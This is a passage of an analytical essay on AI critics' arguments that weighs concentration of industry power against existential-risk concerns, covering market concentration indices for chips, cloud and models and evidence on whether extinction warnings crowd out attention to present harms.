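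Secrecy poses a similar problem. Publishing a model's weights lets anyone study it or build a rival product, but nobody can recall them if a terrorist uses them. Keeping them secret gives a few insiders the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. Sharing the strongest systems with several independent evaluators, without publishing the weights, would reduce both dangers. But it would do little to help start-ups compete. It would therefore satisfy people worried about coups much more than it would satisfy the AI Now Institute, which wants to separate cloud companies from model developers.

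### Why many critics still refuse

Some critics refuse to treat concentrated power and catastrophe as one problem because they don't believe in the catastrophe. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, accepts that AI's problems are widespread and multiplying, but says none involves "a digital demon that kills us all". Lennard objects to framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption while executives grow extremely rich. For critics like these, joining the two concerns would give the claim of catastrophe credibility they think it doesn't deserve.

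AlgorithmWatch comes much closer to agreement but doesn't fully agree. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, describe a path much like Kasirzadeh's, in which human rights violations erode democracy, governments lose the ability to cooperate, and humanity can't deal with existential threats. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, but concede that their claim of a bias against such complicated routes needs more research.

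Loi and colleagues object to the longtermist calculation in which future generations always outweigh people alive today. They conclude that "one framework is designed to override the other", so a joint agenda would always put present harms second. This is a good reason to reject the calculation, but not the arguments of Kasirzadeh or of Kulveit and colleagues, which don't rely on it.

Gradual disempowerment raises a different difficulty for critics who insist on naming the people responsible. Kulveit and colleagues think it could happen without anyone intending it, as managers, ministers and customers each do what suits them. DAIR's demand that builders answer for what they build is much easier to apply to a coup or the underpayment of labellers than to a process with millions of small contributors. A critic could reply that the contributions are far from equal, because a company that lobbies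 against a tax on AI profits influences the outcome more than a customer who asks a chatbot for a recipe.

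## How concentrated the AI industry is

A single Dutch company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, while a dozen or more companies sell access to capable AI models. Whether "a few companies control AI" is true therefore depends on the part of the supply chain and on how concentration is measured. Estimates of concentration among AI models alone differ by more than a factor of ten.

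### From the chip-making machine to the chatbot

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, and the finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML's *Our products* describes EUV lithography as unique to the company, and Reuters' *ASML Keeps Lock on EUV Lithography for AI Chip Boom* (2026) calls ASML's machines the only EUV machines in the world.

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, uses these machines to make chips that other companies design. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts its share of contract chip-making revenue at 72.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9 per cent for Samsung and 5.4 per cent for China's SMIC. Counterpoint Research, another market-research firm, puts TSMC's share at 73 per cent. Both figures include chips for ordinary consumer electronics. TSMC's share of leading AI chips is higher.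 It makes almost all of them, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute.

Nvidia designs most accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. 财联社's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news service, puts Nvidia's share of the accelerator market at about 90 per cent in August 2026. Stanford HAI puts its share of the world's AI computing power at a little over 60 per cent. The gap probably comes from chips that are never sold. Google, for example, designs its own chips, called TPUs, and uses many of them in its own data centres, where they add to the world's computing power but don't count as sales.

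Amazon had 26 per cent of worldwide cloud spending in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19 per cent and Google 16 per cent, according to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), which uses Synergy Research Group's data. Their combined share was 61 per cent. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) puts it at 61 per cent in the same quarter of 2023, 62 per cent in 2024 and 63 per cent in 2025. The combined share has therefore returned to its 2023 level, while the market has more than doubled.

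Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, measures concentration by who owns AI chips. This measure is narrower than general cloud spending, which also covers websites and payroll systems. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone had about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022.

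The companies that make the best-known models mostly own very little of this. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the researchers estimated how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, in units equal to one Nvidia H100 chip:

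| Developer | Estimated compute in use | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

None of the five developers used far more AI compute than the next, and the estimated ranges overlap so much that Google may have used the most. Epoch AI estimates that the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems and advertising, or is used by other cloud customers.

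OpenAI's share of the market for access to AI models fell from 65 per cent in early 2023 to 34 per cent in early 2026, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a paper on the economics of running large models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, went from zero to 13 per cent in 18 months. The four largest sellers still held 81 per cent of the market.

It is harder to establish what share of the public uses each company's AI, because many people use both OpenAI's and Google's products, and Google answers many searches with AI, so people use its models without having chosen them. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's users at around a billion. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) argues that start-ups can't reach customers without the large companies' infrastructure, and cites OpenAI's offer to buy Google's Chrome browser during the government's search monopoly case. In September 2025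 the judge declined to order a sale but barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini assistant. The argument is too strong as a general rule, since OpenAI reached around a billion people without owning a browser, but a newcomer without a product as famous as ChatGPT would find it much harder to reach customers.

### Working out the index for cloud

Adding up the top three shares hides a lot. Three companies with 20 per cent each and three companies with 50, 5 and 5 per cent both come to 60, though the second market has a dominant seller and the first doesn't. Economists and competition authorities therefore use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each company's percentage share and add the squares:

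HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Ten companies of equal size score 1,000. Three companies with 20 per cent each contribute 1,200, while three with 50, 5 and 5 per cent contribute 2,550.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for cloud, which is the sum of the companies' squared percentage market shares, was about 1,360 in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 26, 19 and 16 per cent of the market, which together contributed 1,293. Alibaba and Oracle (4 per cent each), SpaceX (3 per cent), and Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce (2 per cent each) added 53. A dozen companies with about 1 per cent each added 12, and the rest were too small to affect the total much.

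Under the 2023 merger guidelines of the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. The worldwide cloud market is well below that. The agencies also presume that a merger is harmful if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. Merging companies with shares a and b raises the index by 2ab, since (a + b)² is a² + b² + 2ab. A merger of Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses would add 608 and take the index to about 1,970, so the agencies would presume it unlawful. If Amazon bought Oracle's cloud business, the index would rise by 208 but stay below 1,800.

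Akrawi gives a slightly higher index for cloud, 1,410, which is exactly the sum of the squares of the three leaders' market shares in the third quarter of 2025, leaving out all other companies. A year later, the same sum was 1,293. By this measure, cloud became a little less concentrated during the biggest expansion in its history, mainly because Amazon's share fell by three percentage points.

### Where the market's edge falls

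Nobody can calculate the index without first deciding which products compete with one another, and in which countries. Different choices give these results:

| Market | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |
| Accelerators sold | Nvidia, about 90% | At least 8,100 |
| All AI compute, by chip designer | Nvidia, over 60% | At least 3,600 |
| Contract chip-making, by revenue | TSMC, 72.5% | About 5,350 |
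| Cloud, worldwide | Amazon, 26% | About 1,360 |
| Model services | OpenAI, 34% | 2,086 |
| Models, by use on OpenRouter | 19% | About 1,150 |
| Frontier models, by developer | | About 490 |
| Frontier models, by country | | About 5,539 |

*The figure for model services comes from *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* and the last three from Akrawi. The others follow from the shares given above.*

The chip layers look uncompetitive under any reasonable definition of the market. Even if every chip that Google and Amazon design for themselves counts as a rival to Nvidia's, Nvidia's share alone brings the index to twice the American threshold.

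The figure of 1,150 for models comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch between many companies' models. Its customers like to shop around and most ChatGPT users don't, so the figure leaves out those users' loyalty. The figure of 490 is based on the number of models each developer released, which gives a minor model the same weight as one with hundreds of millions of users. The estimate of 2,086 is probably the most useful of the three for judging sellers' power over customers. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* calls that level "moderately concentrated", which was right under the older American guidelines, where the threshold for "highly concentrated" was 2,500, but the 2023 guidelines class it as highly concentrated.

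The highest concentration figure for models treats all American developers as one company and all Chinese developers as another. It rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, although the 2026 figure covers only 23 models released by July. This figure might be useful to an official worried about dependence on foreign technology, but a hospital choosing between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has three competing suppliers, even though all three are American. The national counts also depend on which models are included. Akrawi, using Epoch AI's data, found that Chinese organisations released 79 frontier models in 2025 and American ones 68, while Stanford HAI, using Epoch AI's list of "notable" models, counted 35 Chinese and 59 American.

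The cloud market can also cross the threshold for high concentration when it is measured in a single country. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had between 30 and 40 per cent of British customers' spending on cloud services. Two shares of 30 per cent produce a concentration index of 1,800 even without counting other suppliers. The worldwide average is least informative about large AI developers, the customers who matter most in this dispute. A shop that wants to host a website can choose from hundreds of suppliers, but only a few companies could supply capacity on the scale that Anthropic uses. Its 1.19 million chips at the end of 2025 came to about 7 per cent of the world total that Stanford HAI reports.

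*Mapping the AI Supply Chain (2026)* calculates the index from the number of business relationships each organisation has, rather than from market shares. Compute and hardware score highest, at 0.054 out of a maximum of 1, followed by models at 0.036 and data at 0.026. These scores can't be compared with the merger guidelines, because a billion-dollar contract counts the same as a small one. Hardware still ranks first, as it does in the sales figures. The index can be low even when an industry is very unequal. Among the 1,204 organisations working on models, the busiest tenth had about 85 per cent of the relationships, but these were spread across some 120 organisations.

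### Dependence that market shares leave out

Jai Vipra and Sarah Myers West argued in the AI Now Institute's *Computational Power and AI* that scarce computing power determines who can build large models and on what terms. They also identified near-monopolies at several points in the supply chain. Current figures for ASML, TSMC and Nvidia support their analysis.

Their argument also explains why a moderate concentration index for cloud might be falsely reassuring. The index compares sellers of the same product, but it doesn't account for how easily customers can leave or whether a seller owns part of its customer.

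In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission's staff published a report on three partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. In return for investing, the cloud companies received a share of the developers' equity or revenue, and varying rights to be consulted or to limit what the developers did. The developers also agreed to spend a large part of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for the developers to change cloud supplier, give the cloud companies confidential information about developers they compete with, and leave other developers short of chips and engineers. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

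The British authority had the same worry. In 2024 it counted more than 90 partnerships and investments linking the same few large companies to developers of AI models. But in March 2025 it decided that it couldn't review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft influenced OpenAI without controlling it. The decision illustrates the AI Now Institute's complaint that existing legal tests miss indirect forms of power.

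AI developers have since become less dependent on any single cloud provider. Microsoft is no longer OpenAI's only provider, and Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX as well as from Amazon and Google. A developer with several providers can bargain with each of them. Synergy now ranks Anthropic itself among the ten largest cloud providers, so it competes, in a small way, with the companies it rents from. Still, all of these providers need chips from the same factories, and most of them sell models that compete with those of the developers they supply.

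Capital spending shows how expensive it would be to join them. *Fortune* reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Not all of this is for AI; Amazon, for example, also builds warehouses. OpenAI's commitment for compute in 2026 was about $50 billion, according to Epoch AI, less than a quarter of Amazon's total. Critics reasonably conclude that only companies already making enormous profits elsewhere can build at this scale. But the spending is also a sign of rivalry, since companies that had divided a market between them would have little reason to outspend one another.

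Universities have almost stopped producing notable AI models on their own. Stanford HAI counted 102 notable models for 2025, of which companies produced 93 (91.2 per cent) and universities working alone produced two. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba accounted for 45 of the 102. Developers released 81 of the models without their training code, which makes it hard for outsiders to reproduce results or check safety claims. These figures support Meredith Whittaker's argument that companies have captured the means of studying AI. Industry's share is little evidence of how much companies compete with each other, because it would be just as high if 93 different firms had made one model each.

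Power can also concentrate inside a company. According to *Fortune*'s account of Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, the seven co-founders hold, through a company they own, a single share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything except the board. A trust whose members may not directly hold the company's stock elects most of the directors. Founders who want to put caution before profit would need some such protection from impatient shareholders, but it protects them equally well if their judgement is bad. People outside the company have no vote in either case. Market shares don't measure this kind of control. If regulators split the industry into twenty companies whose founders had the same voting power, measured market concentration would fall, but a small number of people would still make the decisions.

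### Competition above a narrow base

Brennan and colleagues recall that at the start of 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI and Inflection AI looked like challengers that might disrupt the market. Two years later, they found that the list of important companies had hardly changed. Inflection's case supports them, since most of its staff went to Microsoft in 2024. But by 2025 their own list included xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, and DeepSeek had also become a serious competitor. Entry was therefore possible, at least for someone with Musk's money or for a well-funded company in China. xAI lost its independence in 2026, when SpaceX, which Musk also runs, bought it.

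Chinese developers fit least well with the view that whoever owns the compute controls AI. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. (The estimate leaves out smuggled chips, and Chinese developers can also rent capacity abroad.) Yet in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent in Stanford HAI's comparison. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models without asking permission. By the end of 2026 the best of these models were some months behind the American leaders. A model from a few months ago is good enough for a business that wants to summarise documents, so having that option limits what OpenAI can charge.

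Choosing and cleaning data carefully can make up for some lack of hardware. Stanford HAI describes a model from the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, that matched xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly ninety times fewer parameters because its developers had prepared their data this way. But on a set of competition mathematics problems from 2025, a model from the same family scored 78 per cent, while Grok 4 scored about 93.

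Prices are better evidence of competition than the number of companies. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Much of this comes from technical progress, and a monopolist whose costs fell would cut prices too, but usually by a smaller proportion. For example, if nobody will pay more than 20 cents for a task and demand grows steadily as the price falls, a monopolist makes the most profit by charging 15 cents when its costs are 10 cents a task, and 10.5 cents when they are 1 cent. Its costs fall by 90 per cent, but its price falls by only 30 per cent. A 13-fold fall looks much more like companies undercutting one another. Investors may be subsidising part of it, though, and the subsidy could end once weaker companies have left the market.

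Training the newest models, meanwhile, is getting more expensive. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* found that a model that cost twice as much to train tends to be priced only about 35 per cent higher, and suggests that developers spread the cost over more and more users. A new developer with few users can't do that. So although competition keeps down the price of what AI could already do last year, most people don't try to reach the frontier because of the expense.

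Profits are highest where the index is highest. 财联社 reports that Nvidia's best accelerators sell for about $30,000 each and that its profit margin is 75 per cent, about 20 percentage points above its nearest competitor's. If that margin applies to these accelerators, each costs roughly $7,500 to make and would sell for less than $17,000 at the competitor's margin. Model developers, by contrast, were losing billions of dollars in the period covered by *Artificial Power*. Brennan and colleagues took the losses as a sign of a bubble. The losses also suggest that in 2025 developers had much less power over their customers than Nvidia had over developers.

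Nvidia's customers are trying to depend on it less. About three quarters of Google's AI compute already comes from its own chips, which it has begun to sell to others. OpenAI is developing a chip with Broadcom, Anthropic has signed contracts worth tens of billions of dollars for alternatives to Nvidia's chips, and around 150 companies are working on their own designs. Many of these chips are meant for inference (running finished models), which needs less versatile chips than training does. These efforts have had little effect so far. *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) describes Nvidia's dominance as spreading from training into inference. Political pressure on both sides may reduce that dominance in China, where analysts expect local chips to largely replace Nvidia's, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators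 to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

If Google and Amazon took a large part of Nvidia's business, the accelerator market would be more competitive, but two of the three largest cloud companies would become more powerful. TSMC's position would probably change little, because it makes almost all the leading designs. Its most advanced production lines were fully booked in the second quarter of 2026.

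The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the AI Now Institute's view that AI is fundamentally about power concentrated in Big Tech. Several companies compete hard to sell models, which benefits customers, but they all depend on a few cloud companies, which have some competition, and on three hardware companies, which have very little. Customers are only some of the people affected. Cheap models don't raise a Nairobi data labeller's wages or give a data centre's neighbours a say in its electricity supply, so the critics' complaint about accountability can still hold even when a market is competitive enough for a merger regulator.

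### Whether talk of extinction had anything to do with it

Even if the AI industry is as concentrated as its harshest critics say, existential-risk framing may not have caused any of that concentration. Most of the dominant positions predate the warnings of 2023. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* notes that Amazon has led the cloud market since it took shape about twenty years ago. ASML and TSMC built their leads through decades of engineering and investment, and the high cost of a factory discourages competitors whether or not people worry about existential risk.

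Changes in concentration since the warnings don't settle the matter either. The index for model services fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, while extinction was often in the news. Over roughly the same period, the five largest owners of AI compute increased their share. A critic could say that the alarm slowed the fall in the index and helped the largest compute owners gain share. Someone on the other side could attribute both changes to ChatGPT's success. Concentration might also have produced the extinction framing, because the heads of a few very rich companies can easily get their fears into the newspapers.

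To connect the industry's concentration to fear of extinction, a critic would need to find a decision that this fear changed and trace its effect on the market. A competition authority's files might show that officials dropped a case because they thought a few large developers would be easier to supervise than many small ones. The British decision on Microsoft and OpenAI was based on a legal test of control, so it isn't an example. The cost of complying with a safety law might drive out small developers, which one could check by comparing how many new developers appeared before and after the law, in places with and without it. Investors' internal papers might show that they funded the leading developers because they expected AGI to be dangerous and wanted careful companies to build it.

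American export controls on chips are the most promising place to look for an effect of extinction fears on who owns compute. The controls clearly affected ownership, and China's share has been falling partly because of them. But the first sweeping controls date from October 2022, a month before ChatGPT and seven months before the extinction statement, and officials justified them mainly by China's military ambitions. Fear of extinction may have helped persuade officials to tighten the controls later. Their memoranda from 2023 onwards would show whether it did.

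## Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms

The critics' most common charge is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Evidence could test this as a claim about crowding out, meaning that present harms get less attention than they would have if nobody had been talking about extinction. Suppose a newspaper runs ten technology stories a week, four of them about harms such as discrimination. If it adds three stories on extinction and drops three about new phones, it has not crowded out coverage of those harms. But if its stories on harms increase from four to five when they would have increased to eight without the extinction coverage, some coverage of harms has been crowded out, even though a before-and-after count would show an increase.

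Evidence about readers' worries is of little use for judging what committees do, because the limits on attention differ. A person can worry about two things at once without worrying less about either. A newspaper can add pages online but has only one lead story, foundations and research councils have limited budgets, and a legislative committee can't use the same hearing time for two subjects.

### What readers worry about

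Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim on individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Each participant in the three main groups read five headlines with their opening text. One group read about AI as a catastrophic risk, another about immediate harms, and another about benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely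 each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

The headlines about catastrophe did have an effect. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after catastrophe headlines | Adjusted p-value |
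|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Size of impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they had 69 hypotheses, and at the usual threshold of 0.05, three or four would look true by chance even if none were.

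Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is statistically convincing. The only decrease, 0.42 in the second experiment, narrowly missed the threshold. It did not recur in the third, which had a larger sample but no British participants, so it could conceivably reflect a British reaction. The third experiment's unadjusted p-values imply that ratings of either likelihood or impact are unlikely to have fallen by more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, which is good evidence against a large effect on individuals.

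*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false. It also suggests that worries about AI usually reinforce one another. The increases in the table are only weak evidence for that idea, because the control group had read nothing and some of the increase may come from reading any bad news about AI.

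The experiments also can't show how years of repeated exposure affect people, or how an editor or a senator decides what to work on. Participants could rate every danger highly, but people with a fixed budget have to choose which ones to prioritize. Hoes was more careful than the essay, saying in a University of Zurich announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, likewise concludes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation.

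Google searches give a rough idea of how people behaved outside a survey. Interest in most of the prominent critics and their organisations held steady or rose after the warnings of spring 2023. In a simple statistical model of searches since January 2022, a rise of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.3 in interest in the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of 0.3 in interest in copyright. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model assumes that nothing besides general interest in AI drives both kinds of search, which is doubtful. Still, Meredith Whittaker, Emily Bender and Arvind Narayanan all gained Twitter followers unusually fast around the time of the warnings. The warnings may have brought critics a larger audience because journalists covering them needed someone to dispute them.

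### What the news covers

Counts of news coverage give extinction very different shares, largely because researchers define the category differently:

| Place and period | Category that includes extinction | Its share | Largest other category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 countries, January 2022 to October 2024 | Existential risks | 7.2% of articles | Societal risks, 50.6% |
| United States, same period | System safety, failures and limitations | 20.0% of articles | Socioeconomic and environmental harms, 37.3% |
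| Spain, December 2022 to November 2023 | Risks to civilisation and humanity | 27.7% of statements | Risks to individuals, 26.5% |

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the negative effects of AI reported in 16,312 news articles. Privacy, discrimination and other legal matters appeared in 32.9 per cent of the articles, more than four times the share for existential risks. This is the strongest evidence that extinction did not dominate the news in the period studied. But the environment appeared in only 1.9 per cent, and the count does not measure coverage of concentrated power, the critics' central concern. The researchers left out the categories that GPT-4o recognised poorly, including one for the structure of power.

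The same team's second count, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), puts ordinary malfunctions and human extinction in one category. Within it, left-leaning American outlets mostly covered problems such as a chatbot's weak safeguards, while right-leaning ones wrote more about AI wiping out humanity. The 20 per cent is therefore an upper limit on extinction's share, which is probably much lower.

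The Spanish figures support the critics most strongly. García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in the public debate*, collected 2,705 articles from six news outlets and classified 547 statements in them about who or what AI put at risk. Civilisation and humanity appeared most often and the environment least often, at 0.9 per cent. Companies made up 21.5 per cent of the voices in the debate, and charities and campaign groups made up 3.8 per cent.

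However, the leading category also includes autonomous weapons, espionage and disinformation campaigns. The team found its statements by searching for the word "risk", which favours dangers that have not happened yet. For example, a reporter describing a woman's wrongful arrest after a false facial-recognition match need not use the word.

The monthly figures, though a crude test, suggest that talk of extinction crowded out other risks only slightly, if at all. Statements about civilisation and humanity peaked at 31 in May 2023 and 42 in November, the month of the Bletchley summit. They made up more than 40 per cent of the total in both months, so other risks lost share. Statements about other risks were still above their monthly average of 33, with 38 in May and 58 in November. But the outlets were also publishing more about AI, and per hundred articles there were 12 statements about other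 risks in May and 14 in November, against about 15 over the whole year.

García-Orosa and colleagues attribute May's figure partly to the Center for AI Safety's statement, but the Center published it on 30 May, so it could have affected the count for only two days. Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google at the start of the month is a more likely cause.

News about AI is more negative in North America than elsewhere, but that is not good evidence of a preoccupation with extinction. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. It estimated that a North American article had a 33 per cent chance of being negative if it was about AI and a 41 per cent chance if it was about another subject. North American articles were 15 percentage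 points more likely than those from other regions to draw a cautionary lesson about AI, but only 5 points more likely after adjustment for their more negative tone. The lessons typical of North America also included exploitation, greed and bias, which are the critics' own themes.

Other subjects may draw more attention away from present harms than extinction does. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive coverage with an economic slant. Stories about product launches leave a newspaper less room to report on harms such as wage theft, whether or not it also mentions extinction. Present harms may also go unreported because some places have too few reporters. The Columbia Journalism Review, in an article on data centres near El Paso, quotes the view that some companies deliberately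 build where local news is scarce.

AI may also be taking space from other subjects. Simon (2026), in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, searched more than 1,600 English-language news outlets and found that AI coverage stayed at around 10 per cent from January 2025 to June 2026, while climate change received very little coverage. If AI is displacing other subjects, stories about extinction and stories about facial recognition could both have taken space from climate change.

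These counts stop before the warnings of September 2026, when extinction was more prominent than the averages in them. Bonilla (2026), in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, an article for the conservative media monitor NewsBusters, complained that two American networks had presented the day's top story with alarm. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accused the press of spending weeks on "hyperbolic doomsday gibberish". Only one story can lead the evening news, so the warnings displaced another, but on most evenings that story would not have been about biased algorithms.

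### What researchers discuss and funders pay for

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made the critics' case to AI researchers on 2 December 2025, in a keynote at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Princeton University's *Zeynep Tufekci Delivers Keynote Address at neurIPS 2025 in San Diego, CA* (2025) puts her audience at nearly 10,000. The NeurIPS abstract of her talk, *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, argues that doom and optimism both treat AGI or superintelligence as the pivotal moment. Tufekci wanted people to understand generative AI on its own terms, as a technology that causes upheaval by making difficult things easy and scarce things abundant.

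When Tufekci raised immediate risks such as chatbot addiction at a conference, someone in the audience objected that people already knew about them. She answered, "I don't really see these discussions", and said that she kept hearing about mass unemployment versus human extinction. Landymore recounts the exchange in *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They’re Creating*, citing an article by Alex Reisner in *The Atlantic*. Reisner noticed the same neglect of present harms in Yoshua Bengio, who worried at the conference that powerful AI might one day sway public opinion but did not mention the fake videos already doing so.

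The objection and Tufekci's answer are compatible, since a problem can be familiar to specialists and still get little discussion. The six-country study of news coverage gives her some support, as over-reliance on AI and loss of human agency formed its least-covered category, at 9.3 per cent of articles. But one of the two subjects she was tired of was unemployment, which many critics also count among AI's harms, so talk of extinction can't be the only thing drawing attention away. Her remark was also an impression, and other specialists had not forgotten the critics' concerns. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, 23.5 per cent put the centralisation of power among their three greatest worries for the next five years, slightly more than chose dangerous capabilities.

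Academic papers on existential risk do neglect the subjects that concern the critics. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers and found that few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. This is a fair criticism of those papers, which predict a catastrophe without saying much about who would build and run the machines. But it isn't evidence that talk of extinction draws attention away from these subjects, because the review covered only papers about existential risk and had nothing to compare them with. Testing that claim would require knowing whether the same academics, journals or grants would otherwise have dealt with corporate power.

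Grants to the critics' organisations grew in 2023, the year of the extinction warnings. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. Ford's support for DAIR rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

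These foundations were already committed to such work, so they are the least likely funders to abandon it. Much of the money for existential risk has come from other people. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* names the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, along with Sam Bankman-Fried, as the main funders of hundreds of organisations. If they would not have paid for research on discrimination anyway, their donations took nothing from it directly. Crowding out is more likely when both subjects compete for the same resources, such as a government research budget or the graduate students in a computer science department. A donor can create new fellowships much faster than universities can train people to fill them.

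### Hearings, laws and votes

Politicians have taken up the language of extinction. Bareis and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning to the European Parliament in September 2023. They also cite Bengio's appointment to chair a working group on the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the vetoed California bill on catastrophic risk, which the Center had helped to draft. They are wrong to credit the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to bring existential risk to the centre of American policy. He has campaigned against the idea, and the Spanish study quotes him comparing "the AI risk cult" to a millenarian sect.

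The genuine examples show that extinction got onto the agenda, but not that it displaced another subject. In 2023 members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on liability for AI content, privacy, workers' rights, disclosure, elections, deepfakes and transparency. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". Only one of Senator Schumer's nine forums was devoted to extinction. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee in Britain said exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers.

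The Bletchley summit is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. That was a reasonable way to divide the work, provided the other bodies did their share. To show that the summit drew attention away from present harms, a critic would have to find a British bill or inquiry on a subject such as algorithmic firing that officials delayed because they were busy with the summit.

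Lennard, writing in the Intercept on 14 September 2026, found it suspicious that Altman, Amodei and Musk issued their warnings just as people of different political views were uniting against data centres and AI in classrooms. She declined to speculate about what the executives really believed, but wrote that talk of existential risk was in any case a "highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms.

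The coincidence is real but proves little, because opposition to data centres had long been growing and the timing would have looked suspicious in almost any week that year. *Media trends analysis*, by the public-relations agency Be There Before, found that coverage of data centres had more than doubled in a year. This is a rough commercial count, but it suggests that the press was not ignoring the subject.

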